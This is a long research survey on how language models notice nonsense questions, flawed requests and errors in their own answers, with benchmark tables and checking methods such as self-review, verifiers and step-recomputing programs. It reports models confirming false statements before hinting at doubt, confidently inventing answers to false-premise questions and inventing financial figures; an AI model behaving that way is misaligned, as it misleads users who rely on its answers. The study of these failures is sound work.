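In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (June 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Paper Assistant Tool on SPOT's 29 equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science. Gemini found 55% of them in a single pass, and the Paper Assistant Tool found 90%. The tool divides a paper into parts, gives the most computing time to the densest ones, and has the model review each part with access to the whole paper. It then merges the reports and checks them with a web search.

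These figures aren't directly comparable with o3's 21%, because Jayaram and colleagues graded more leniently and left out the duplicated images, which o3 never found. They also didn't measure false alarms on these papers. When researchers tried an earlier version of the tool on their conference papers before submitting them, 56% of respondents at one conference and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. A common complaint was that it marked correct proofs as wrong.

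*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (November 2026) planted 100 errors in papers and ran several models and paid review services on them. GPT-5.5 caught the most errors, 71, and made 512 comments, about seven for each planted error it caught, which gives some idea of how much reading such a tool creates. With less reasoning, it caught 66 and made 704 comments. Reviewer3, a paid service, caught the fewest, 30. Nobody checked whether the comments that didn't match a planted error were right, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

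All these benchmarks mix numerical errors with other kinds. A rough estimate cannot expose a faulty proof, so a model might do well on SPOT's proofs and still miss a dose that is ten times too high.

### Nonsense questions in 2026

The best evidence on whether recent models spot implausible claims without being asked to comes from questions that sound technical but mean nothing. BullshitBench v2, by Peter Gostev, has 100 such questions across software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three judge models classify each response by whether it clearly rejects the question, partly challenges it, or treats it as valid. In 2026, Arena, a platform that compares AI models, published results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

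| Model | Clear rejections |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

Newer models did not always score higher. Google's score fell from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Anthropic's rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The ranking partly reflects how a model responds. The main objection in ashitaorbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the benchmark, is that the score rewards a flat refusal to engage and so mixes the ability to detect nonsense with a style of response. This matters for a model like GPT-5.5. According to the benchmark's code repository, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, its chat version clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions in May 2026 and partly challenged another 39, so it noticed something wrong in 73. The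 benchmark also has no sound questions, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Readers can easily miss a partial challenge to a false statement. For a study with human readers, *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) collected responses in which models praised or confirmed a false statement at least twice before hinting that it was wrong. A benchmark might count such a response as a detection even though the user ends up believing the statement.

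Chen, Wu and Chang (2026), in *RPCBench*, tested models on requests with less obvious flaws. They wrote 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations of films, books, news, products and local businesses, and gave 11 models the data needed to see each flaw. One user, for example, asks for a book with a font larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't list font sizes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each detected 58 to 60% of the flaws without being asked to, and Llama 3.1 8B detected 19%.

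Here the three developers' models score almost the same, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on BullshitBench. A model that is good at rejecting obvious nonsense is evidently not always good at handling a request that is reasonable except for one missing or contradictory detail. An implausible number in a user's question is more like such a detail than like obvious nonsense.

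*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on users' own devices. The model gave a confident invented answer to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist, but wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 sound questions. Other small models invented answers far less often; Llama's rate, for example, was 56 percentage points lower.

The on-device model raises so few false alarms that it has room to object much more often. But the results from asking GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for problems suggest that simply telling a model to be more critical also adds many false alarms.

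### Why models answer instead of objecting

Strohmaier and colleagues argue that models turn the words of a problem straight into a calculation without building a picture of the situation, much as the pupils did with the sheep and goats. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, survey similar explanations for other failures. One is that training to predict the next token favours completing familiar patterns. Another is that a model that learns only from text has no experience of the physical world.

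Li and colleagues suggest instead that training rewards models for completing a task rather than criticising it, so a model may well detect the problem but has learned to answer anyway.

The evidence favours the explanation from training. Telling o4-mini to look for faults raised its detection rate from 4% to 74%, much more than we would expect if the model had no picture of the situation. It had to explain each flaw, so it couldn't have reached that rate by objecting to everything. DeepSeek-R1 described the contradiction about the yarn in its reasoning but left it out of its answer. Minerva-7B had the right facts and failed to use them mainly when the question assumed the falsehood was true.

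Models could learn from benchmarks to accept nonsensical questions. Strohmaier and colleagues drew 100 problems at random from SVAMP, a popular set of arithmetic problems, and found that nine were nonsensical. A grading program that compares only the final number would mark a model wrong for objecting to any of these, and a model trained with it would learn not to object.

Size can't be the main cause of the large gaps between developers, because DeepSeek V3.2 has more parameters than Qwen 3.5 but rejected 13% of the nonsense questions, while Qwen rejected 78%. Arena concludes that detecting nonsense is a trainable skill. That seems likely, but the companies' training methods differ in many ways, and we can't tell from the scores which differences matter.

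Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps models spot implausible claims. Arena found that extended reasoning made several model families worse at rejecting nonsense, and suggests that training for reasoning teaches models to solve whatever they are given. But in the experiment by Li and colleagues, switching on reasoning increased how often Qwen3-235B detected problems without being asked, from 25% to 35%.

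The reward for answering can't explain every failure, however. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to answer questions. It compared the probabilities that each model gave to two sentences, one describing an impossible event and the other a merely unlikely one. In the hardest pairs, the impossible sentence contained a word that fitted the topic. For example, a car might get a parking ticket from "the brake" in the impossible sentence and from "the explorer" in the unlikely one.

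No model beat chance on these pairs, and many did worse than chance, in both English and the smaller Mandarin set. In a separate test of one model family at ten sizes, the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. Nobody had rewarded these models for answering, so something else must explain their errors, and reliance on associated words fits well. But the impossible sentences all described objects acting like people, and none involved quantities. The probability a model assigns to a sentence is also not a judgement about whether the sentence could be true. A model may assign "explorer" a low probability just because explorers are rarely mentioned with parking.

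Stronger evidence that models don't picture the situation comes from one of the classic trick problems, which asks how many short pieces of rope must be tied together to span a given distance. The knots use up some of the rope, so dividing the distance by the length of a piece gives too few. The five models tried the problem 25 times in all, and only GPT-5 got it right, once. The problem contains no contradiction, and objecting to it wouldn't help, because the solver has to imagine tying the rope.

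The explanation from training therefore fits best when the model can detect the contradiction or falsehood when asked. When nothing in the text signals the fault, as with a harvest that lasts 22 years, failure to represent the situation remains a plausible cause. Even when asked, the models that Li and colleagues tested missed between 22% and 47% of the flaws, and objecting more readily would not have helped with those.

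## Spotting implausible claims in the model's own answer

A model checks its answer using the same knowledge that produced it, so a second estimate will usually repeat any mistake. A wrong number early in an answer also makes later text more likely to be consistent with it, which makes the error harder to catch.

Researchers can separate these two problems by editing the model's own reply to include a mistake the model can recognise. If the model doesn't correct it, missing knowledge can't be the reason.

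### The same error in a question and in a reply

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested 14 open-weight models, all non-reasoning or with their reasoning mode off, on identically worded errors in two conditions. In one, the user's message contains both a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model responds. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the model continues from the wrong answer, which has been placed at the start of its own reply.

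The table gives the share of problems on which the models went on to reach the right answer, averaged over all 14.

| Problems | Source of the errors | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | Planted | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| 1,313 school word problems | Planted by GPT-4.1 | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| 448 harder mathematics problems | Real mistakes by language models | 62% | 20% | 50% |

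Tsui calls the gap between the two conditions the self-correction blind spot. If *p*_own is the share of errors that a model corrects in its own reply and *p*_user the share it corrects in the user's message, then

blind spot = 1 − *p*_own / *p*_user.

On the school problems, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 65.2% of the errors in the user's message but only 1.9% of those in its own reply, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%. The average blind spot over all models and problem sets was 64.5%. Two closed models had somewhat smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025. Sonnet 4 still corrected only 43% of the trivial errors in its own reply, compared with nearly all of those in the user's message.

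Part of the gap may come from whether the answer looks finished, rather than from whose error it is. A wrong answer from a user calls for a response, but when the model's own reply already reads "The answer is 3", the model can stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the two explanations.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models evidently could correct most of these errors once something made them continue. Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, though, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to change a right answer.

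### Where the habit comes from

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. People rarely write answers that contain a mistake followed by its correction. In five common collections of such examples, the typical answer contains no words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections of answers written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 of these words in one collection and 170 in the other.

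To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples were about subjects other than mathematics, so the model can't have learned much arithmetic from them. On the school problems, it now corrected 36% of the errors in its own reply, up from 1.9%. But it also corrected fewer of the user's errors, 56% instead of 65%, and this drop accounts for part of the reduction in the blind spot. If that figure had stayed at 65%, the blind spot on these problems would have been 44% instead of 35%.

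Tsui also found a consistent difference between the model's internal activations in the two conditions. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for a user's error raised Llama's correction rate on the school problems from 1.9% to 26%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly changed the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

In a theoretical follow-up, *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) try to derive how strong a word like "Wait" must be to trigger a correction. Their central theorem requires the strength to exceed a threshold, but the proof arrives at the opposite inequality, so the theory doesn't yet explain the effect.

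### Errors that the models made themselves

The results are very different for errors that a model made on its own. Tsui took wrong answers that three small models from 2024 had given and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors as if a user had written them. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

| Model | Mathematics, first set | Mathematics, second set | Factual questions |
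|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 6.1% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.4% | – | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9% | 4.3% | 10.8% |

Some of the mathematics was at olympiad level, but leaving out the hardest problems raised the rates in the first set only to between 10% and 13%. By contrast, Llama 3.1 8B had corrected 65% of the planted errors in the user's message, and Qwen2.5 7B had corrected 90%. Planted errors are easier to correct because they sit in problems that the model can often solve, whereas its own errors come from problems it has just failed.

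Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors caused by a missing habit, because in those cases the model clearly had the knowledge to do better. The other 90% or so are ambiguous, because the model may not know the right answer, may not look critically at a user's text either, or may notice an error without being able to fix it, which the test counts as a failure.

If a model's main obstacle is noticing its errors, telling it what is wrong should help. *ReFlect* (2026) tested this on 300 difficult reasoning problems with two 70-billion-parameter models, using several forms of feedback, including written criticism and program output. With every form, the revision step produced a right answer only 5% to 16% of the time. Some of the feedback may have been poor, but the result is better explained by missing knowledge than by a missing habit of checking.

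Stronger models may correct their own errors less often than weaker ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a more accurate DeepSeek model did. The paper's explanation is that weaker models make more shallow mistakes, which are easy to fix, while a strong model's errors tend to lie deeper in its reasoning.

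Practice on planted errors also transfers poorly to a model's own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models to recognise and correct mistakes they had inserted into worked solutions. This did not significantly improve the models' performance, even on simple tasks. When a model caught one of its own errors, it often repeated it in the correction. Tsui fine-tuned on natural reasoning instead of inserted mistakes, but measured the 76% improvement on inserted mistakes, so it may not carry over to the model's own.

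Knowledge is also not enough without the habit of checking. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to summarise financial reports and counted how often it invented sums of money. The original model did so in 5.4% of summaries. After training on financial language alone, the rate was 65% to 82%, depending on the amount of training. Adding exercises in financial calculation improved the model's arithmetic but raised the rate to 91%, because the model had learned to produce figures without learning to leave them out when the source gave none.

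For small non-reasoning models, most uncorrected errors probably come from missing knowledge, and a minority from not checking. A reminder to check can help only with that minority. Missing knowledge also limits how much a model can gain from reviewing its answer in a fresh session, where the answer looks like someone else's text. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends such reviews partly because of Tsui's results, but didn't measure whether they remove the blind spot.

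### What re-checking achieves in reasoning models

Reasoning models do habitually check their own answers. Their blind spot on Tsui's benchmark was small. It was sometimes negative, which means that they corrected errors in their own replies more often than in the user's message. Their reasoning is full of phrases like "let me double-check", but most of this checking changes nothing.

In *First Try Matters* (October 2025), Kang, Deng and colleagues analysed 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight open-weight reasoning models. They used another language model to mark every point where a solution reached a possible final answer, and counted everything after the first one as re-checking. More than 90% of the re-checks confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. Usually fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Re-checking took up 17% to 48%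 of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how useful re-checking is, because most re-checks follow a right answer and have nothing to correct. The share of wrong first answers that re-checking repairs matters more. When Kang and colleagues stopped one of the models, Qwen3-8B, at its first answer, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so 19.1% of its first answers were wrong. Re-checking repaired the equivalent of 3.8 percentage points, or about a fifth of those errors.

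That fifth is a net figure, because re-checking can also spoil right answers. If *p* is the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong ones that re-checking repairs, and *s* the share of right ones that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*r* − *ps*.

If 80% of a model's first answers are right (*p*) and re-checking fixes 20% of the wrong ones (*r*), re-checking raises accuracy as long as it changes fewer than 5% of the right answers to wrong ones. With *p* at 95% and the same *r*, the limit falls to about 1%. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves a similar result for step-by-step checking and tests it on tiny models. Even a weak checker improves accuracy if it doesn't reject too many correct steps.

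In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers after stating them, and it changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of its re-checks repeated the same reasoning, so they were recalculations rather than sanity checks.

In *Self-Verification Dilemma* (February 2026), Long, Jiang and colleagues looked at checks of intermediate results as well as final answers. They had GPT-5 label each step in solutions by four open-weight reasoning models. In many cases, about a third or more of all steps were reflections on the reasoning so far. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of these reflections were re-checks of an earlier result, and the rest were mostly changes of strategy. About 85% to 95% of the re-checks found no error.

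That estimate depends a lot on the sample. Long and colleagues also built a library of 10,000 re-checks from older competition problems, and GPT-5 classified about 30% of them as necessary, meaning that the re-check had found or corrected an error.

The researchers then interrupted every re-check in three of the models by inserting an instruction to move on. The solutions became 11% to 13% shorter, and average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points. So although most re-checks find no errors, the few that do improve accuracy. When the researchers interrupted only the kinds of re-check that had rarely found errors before, two models kept their accuracy and the third lost 0.9 points.

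Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, got a similar result by blocking the word "Wait" whenever the model gave it a low probability. This shortened the output of five models by 8% to 19% with almost no loss of accuracy. Although "Wait" helped Tsui's non-reasoning models, it is often unnecessary in models that already use it frequently.

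Kang et al. and Long et al. both found that reasoning models also check more on easier sets of problems than on harder ones, where errors are more likely.

### Planted errors in arithmetic and units

A check may also be more likely to catch some kinds of error than others. *Fragile Thoughts*, the March 2026 experiment with altered solutions, compared the effects of arithmetic errors and changed units on 13 models, using 100 school word problems for each. The table shows how much accuracy some of the models lost, in percentage points, compared with when they continued an unaltered solution.

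| Model | Loss from an arithmetic error | Loss from a changed unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 58 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56 | 11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25 | 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 3 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | none | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 2 |
| Average of all 13 | 18 | 9 |

The paper concludes that arithmetic errors often prompt a model to check, while unit errors "frequently cascade silently". Its examples show both patterns, but it doesn't count how often models commented on either kind of error. The accuracy figures support the claim only weakly. On average, arithmetic errors lowered accuracy twice as much as unit errors. Unit errors lowered it slightly more for several of the larger models, but a difference of a few points on 100 problems could easily be chance.

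The changed units weren't really errors either, because the converted quantities were correct. They matter only if the final answer has to be in the original unit, and according to the paper, many of the questions didn't name a unit. The experiment therefore tests whether a model returns to the expected unit, not whether it would detect a false conversion such as Mistral's 3,630 metres.

The arithmetic errors also differed in how implausible they were. In one solution, $40 − $7 became $89, which a sanity check would catch because taking money away can't leave someone with more. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo and used $33. In another, 42 + 14 became 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27. No rough estimate would flag 54. The averages combine both kinds of error, so they don't show whether models notice absurd results more readily than small slips.

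In their replies, models referred to "the partial solution" as something they had been given, so the experiment is closer to Tsui's condition where the error is in the user's message than to a test of self-correction.

### Evidence that reasoning models make real corrections

The strongest evidence that reasoning models make genuine corrections comes from experiments in which researchers planted errors in the models' reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. They cut off each model's own correct reasoning at one of five points, inserted a disruption such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, and let the model continue eight times. For most problems, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts.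 Larger models recovered more often, and early disruptions did more damage than late ones.

Expressions of doubt seem to help models recover. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the reasoning, which removed many phrases like "wait" and "let me check", accuracy fell even though the content was still correct. Recovering from irrelevant or misleading text sometimes made the reasoning more than three times as long.

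The researchers used only problems that all nine models had already solved, which guarantees that the models had the necessary knowledge. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning models tend to recover from errors, but not that they can repair errors caused by false beliefs.

Von Recum and colleagues also measured how well models find the first mistake in someone else's worked solution. On multistep arithmetic, o3 found it 91% of the time and GPT-4 only 44%. Training in reasoning doesn't explain all of this gap. The reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B scored almost the same on arithmetic, 76.4% and 76.0%, although the reasoning version was much better at finding mistakes in sorted lists of words.

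A model may also correct an error without mentioning it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open-weight models. In one case, the reasoning carried the error through to a total of $20, but the final answer was the correct $18. On school problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 models corrected the error silently 55% to 78% of the time and openly less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly in 43% of the school problems and 82% of the harder ones.

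The models may have ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again in the final answer. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question and, separately, by making the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". Some silent corrections remained in both tests.

Silent corrections were much rarer when nobody had planted an error. At most 1.9% of all questions had wrong reasoning followed by a right answer, though most of the reasoning was correct to begin with. When the reasoning did reach a wrong conclusion, the final answer was still right in up to 11% of cases, depending on the model and the problems. Like Tsui's models, these reasoning models recovered from planted errors far more often than from their own.

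*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (August 2026) offers more encouraging evidence on errors that arise naturally. It compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on problems with images, using solutions with at least one detected failure. On tasks that reward step-by-step work, reasoning models still reached the right answer two to three times as often as non-reasoning models. On mixed sets of problems, both recovered about equally often, and reasoning models did better mainly because they made fewer errors. Among solutions with a failure, those that included a self-correction were 39 percentage points more likely to end in the right answer. Some of that difference may arise because the errors that models notice are also the easiest to fix.

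## Adding a check by prompt or outside tool

Developers can add a check without retraining the model that answers. They can prompt the model to review its answer, have other models judge the answer, or run a program that redoes the calculation. Any of these checks can also lead to a right answer being replaced with a wrong one, so a rise in accuracy doesn't show how many answers the check fixed and how many it made wrong.

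### Telling a model to review its answer

The best-known result on this method is negative. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise their answer, and answer again given the criticism. The models received no outside information. The table shows the share of correct answers before review and after two rounds of review.

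| Model | School mathematics, before | After | Common-sense questions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |

Every model got worse on both sets. GPT-3.5 kept its answer to about three-quarters of the mathematics problems, and when it changed one, it more often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one than fixed a mistake.

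Earlier studies had reported large gains, but some used the answer key to stop the review as soon as an answer was right. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Each question has five options and the model got up to two more tries, so guessing at random among the remaining options would have raised the score to about 88%. Most of the gain therefore doesn't require an ability to find mistakes.

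Another earlier gain came from a review prompt with instructions that the first prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the first prompt, the first attempts scored 82%, and the review lowered the score to 75%.

Review also uses computation that could be used to sample several answers instead. One round of review takes three calls to the model and lowered GPT-3.5's score on the mathematics problems from 75.9% to 75.1%. Taking the most common of three independent answers, which is also three calls, raised the score of a slightly older GPT-3.5 from 76.7% to 82.5%.

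These models are all from 2023, and later results are more mixed. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models often repair errors planted in their reasoning, even without training as reasoning models. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested a separate review step on 29 open-weight models with three kinds of task. The review lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including closed ones, and found gains in most cases.

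Both studies counted what happened to right and wrong answers separately. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Task | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | School mathematics | 19% | 35% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | School mathematics | 4% | 48% | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes-or-no questions about a text | 5% | 35% | −1.1 |
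| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 0% | 74% | +18.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Hard multiple-choice reasoning | 38% | 20% | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Hard multiple-choice reasoning | 3% | 25% | +1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Expert-level multiple choice | 27% | 16% | +1.2 |

Llama 3.1 8B's large gain is less impressive because only 17% of its first answers were right, far below its usual score on these problems. The first prompt probably gave it too little room to reason. If review always changed 19% of right answers to wrong ones and corrected 35% of wrong answers, it would lower the accuracy of any model that starts above 65%. Even at the DeepSeek model's much better rates, review would lower accuracy for models that start above 92%.

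The logic puzzles are the clearest success. Solving one means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, because the model only has to substitute the values into the conditions. Review removed 66% of the errors, averaged over the five models, and changed at most 2.1% of any model's answers from right to wrong. Checking units or a physical limit is similarly easy. Telling a model to compare the units on both sides of an equation is therefore probably safer than telling it to look for problems in general, though neither study tested this.

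Zhang gave 11 models five different review prompts for the yes-or-no questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it least, while prompts that pushed harder for a different answer caused more additional errors than corrections.

There is less evidence on confident errors. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B often gave the correct answer a lower probability after the review than before. In another, OLMo-3-7B had to reply "keep" or "change" to each of its answers to the school problems. It never clearly replied "change" in 1,301 cases, although only 533 of the answers were right. The 768 wrong answers therefore passed the review without being marked as doubtful.

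### Several verifiers with different prompts

A separate verifier can check for one kind of error at a time. *Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025) made 20 verifiers by giving ten prompts to each of two cheap models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. One prompt was for checking unit conversions step by step, another for checking the mathematics, and another for trying edge cases. Others were for explaining the solution in a different way or looking for common mistakes.

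The answering model first writes 16 solutions. Each verifier then approves or rejects every solution, and the system returns the one with the most approvals. Lifshitz and colleagues chose each subject's verifiers based on how well the set did on practice questions. The mathematics set had six verifiers, including a unit checker and two edge-case checkers.

The table gives the share of 300 competition mathematics problems that each method got right. The reward model is a separate model trained to score answers.

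| Answering model | One try | Most common of 16 answers | Reward model chooses | Verifiers choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.7% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.7% | 70.3% | 71.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.0% | 74.7% | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4o | 68.3% | 77.3% | 80.7% | 76.3% |

The verifiers improved on a single try by 4 to 13 points, but a majority vote achieved much of that gain without any verifier. For the two GPT models, the vote did slightly better than the verifiers, though differences of two or three points on 300 problems could be due to chance. Running six verifiers on 16 solutions also adds 96 calls per problem.

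Choosing among solutions can lose a right answer too. On programming problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94% with one try to 92%.

A narrow check can approve a wrong solution. In one published example, the unit checker approved a wrong solution to a problem that contained no units, because it found no unit errors. This does little harm when the system only has to choose among solutions, since the checker will probably approve all 16 and leave their order unchanged. But it would mislead anyone who read the number of approvals as a measure of confidence.

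The experiment doesn't show how much the unit checker contributed, because Lifshitz and colleagues didn't report results with and without it.

### A program that recomputes every step

A program that redoes the arithmetic in a solution will catch errors that a language model can overlook when checking it. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) combines such a program with a trained scorer.

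1. A small model, Llama 3 8B, lists the quantities given in the problem, each with its value and unit.
2. The answering model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, proposes four possible next steps for each unfinished solution. It has to write every step in a fixed format that names an operation, the quantities the operation uses, and the result with its unit. The operations come from a library of 128 calculations and 15 logical moves.
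3. A program carries out the operation itself. It discards the step if the format is invalid, if the stated value differs from its own by more than about one part in 100,000, or if the units don't match.
4. The scorer rates the remaining steps from 0 to 1 on whether they use the right operation and the right quantities for this problem.
5. The system keeps the eight unfinished solutions with the best total scores and returns to step 2 until it reaches an answer.

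When no operation in the library fits, the model can write ordinary code or text. The program can check that code runs, but it can't evaluate steps such as a geometric insight, so the scorer has to evaluate those without the program's help.

To train the scorer, Zi and colleagues took 140,000 correct steps and made 140,000 wrong ones that would pass the program's checks. GPT-5.2 chose whether to replace the formula with another from the same field or one quantity with another in the same unit, and the program then recalculated the result. The scorer couldn't rely on arithmetic or unit errors to tell the steps apart, so it had to learn which step fitted the problem.

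### One error caught and one missed

Suppose a car of 1,000 kilograms brakes from 72 km/h to 36 km/h, and the problem asks for its kinetic energy before braking. Kinetic energy is ½*mv*², and 72 km/h is 20 metres per second, so the answer is

½ × 1,000 × 20² = 200,000 joules.

Suppose a model calculates the kinetic energy of a 1,000 kg object moving at 72 km/h but doesn't convert the speed to metres per second. It gets ½ × 1,000 × 72² = 2,592,000 and labels the result joules. The formula and multiplication are correct, and a check on dimensions alone would miss the error because km/h and m/s are both units of speed. A program that tracks units would convert the speed, get 200,000 joules and reject the step.

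Now suppose the model converts correctly but uses the speed after braking, 10 metres per second. It gets

½ × 1,000 × 10² = 50,000 joules.

The program repeats the calculation and gets 50,000. The unit is right, the result breaks no physical limit, and 50,000 joules is a reasonable energy for a moving car. But the answer is a quarter of the correct value. Rejecting it requires a check that accounts for the word "before" in the question, which the scorer is meant to provide.

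If the problem had instead asked how much energy the brakes absorbed, swapping the two speeds would have given −150,000 joules, and a check on the sign would have caught the error.

### What the program and the scorer each contributed

Zi and colleagues measured how often the system picked a correct answer from eight attempts by Qwen2.5-7B. The last column gives the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, which is the highest score any selection method could reach.

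| Problems | One try | Most common answer | Scorer alone | Program and scorer | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 73.0% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 83.1% | 88.8% |
| Olympiad | 38.0% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 48.5% | 58.5% |
| Minerva | 37.2% | 42.7% | 41.5% | 43.2% | 57.7% |
| Average of six sets | 41.0% | 48.1% | 47.8% | 51.5% | 61.4% |

On average, the scorer alone did no better than a majority vote. The program added 3.7 points, but on the Minerva problems the full system beat the vote by only half a point.

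A second test measured whether the system could find the first mistake in a worked solution. With the program, the system found 56.8% of the mistakes in the hardest set, up from 48.5%, and passed 82.5% of the correct solutions, up from 79.5%. The program can only reject steps, so it can't by itself explain why more correct solutions passed. The scorer was probably stricter in one run than in the other.

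The researchers also added the parts one at a time. The fixed format made almost no difference. On the MATH solutions, adding the program raised the error-finding score by 4.3 points, adding an ordinary scorer raised it by another 3.4, and training the scorer on the swapped steps raised it by another 3.8. Both kinds of swap seem to matter. A scorer trained only on swapped formulas averaged 71.2 and one trained only on swapped quantities averaged 70.9, while one trained on a mixture of both averaged 75.4.

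Discarding bad steps early also meant that the scorer ran 28% less often, which suggests that the program rejected about 28% of the proposed steps.

The closest result to a measure of confident errors is a comparison with ordinary Python code. Code can run without an error message and still give a wrong answer, which the researchers call a silent failure. On 100 long problems, the Python version got 67% right and failed silently on 21%. The full system got 78% right and failed silently on 5%. Silent failures fell by 16 points while accuracy rose by 11, so some of the remaining errors had become visible.

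The tool helps less when the program can check fewer of the operations. In algebra and calculus, the program couldn't check 4% of them, and the full system beat a standard scorer by 4.5 points. In geometry, it couldn't check 38.5%, and the advantage fell to 3.2 points. The process also depends on the list of quantities from step 1, which was incomplete or wrong for about one problem in 20. The program doesn't check those quantities, so an error in one can carry through every later calculation. All these results come from using models with 7 billion parameters to answer the problems, and larger models make fewer arithmetic errors for the program to catch.

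### Checking dimensions before the analysis starts

Some agent systems check dimensions before they calculate anything. *AI Buckingham* (Cheng, Zhang and He, November 2026) describes one that searches experimental data for dimensionless numbers, which are combinations of quantities whose units cancel. A well-known example is the Reynolds number, which helps predict whether a flow is smooth or turbulent.

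A language model first reads a description of the problem and assigns dimensions to every quantity. The system retrieves definitions from a library of 247 physical quantities, and a second model call compares them with the assignments. If they conflict, the first model has to revise its assignments. A program then works out which combinations are dimensionless and searches the data for the ones that matter.

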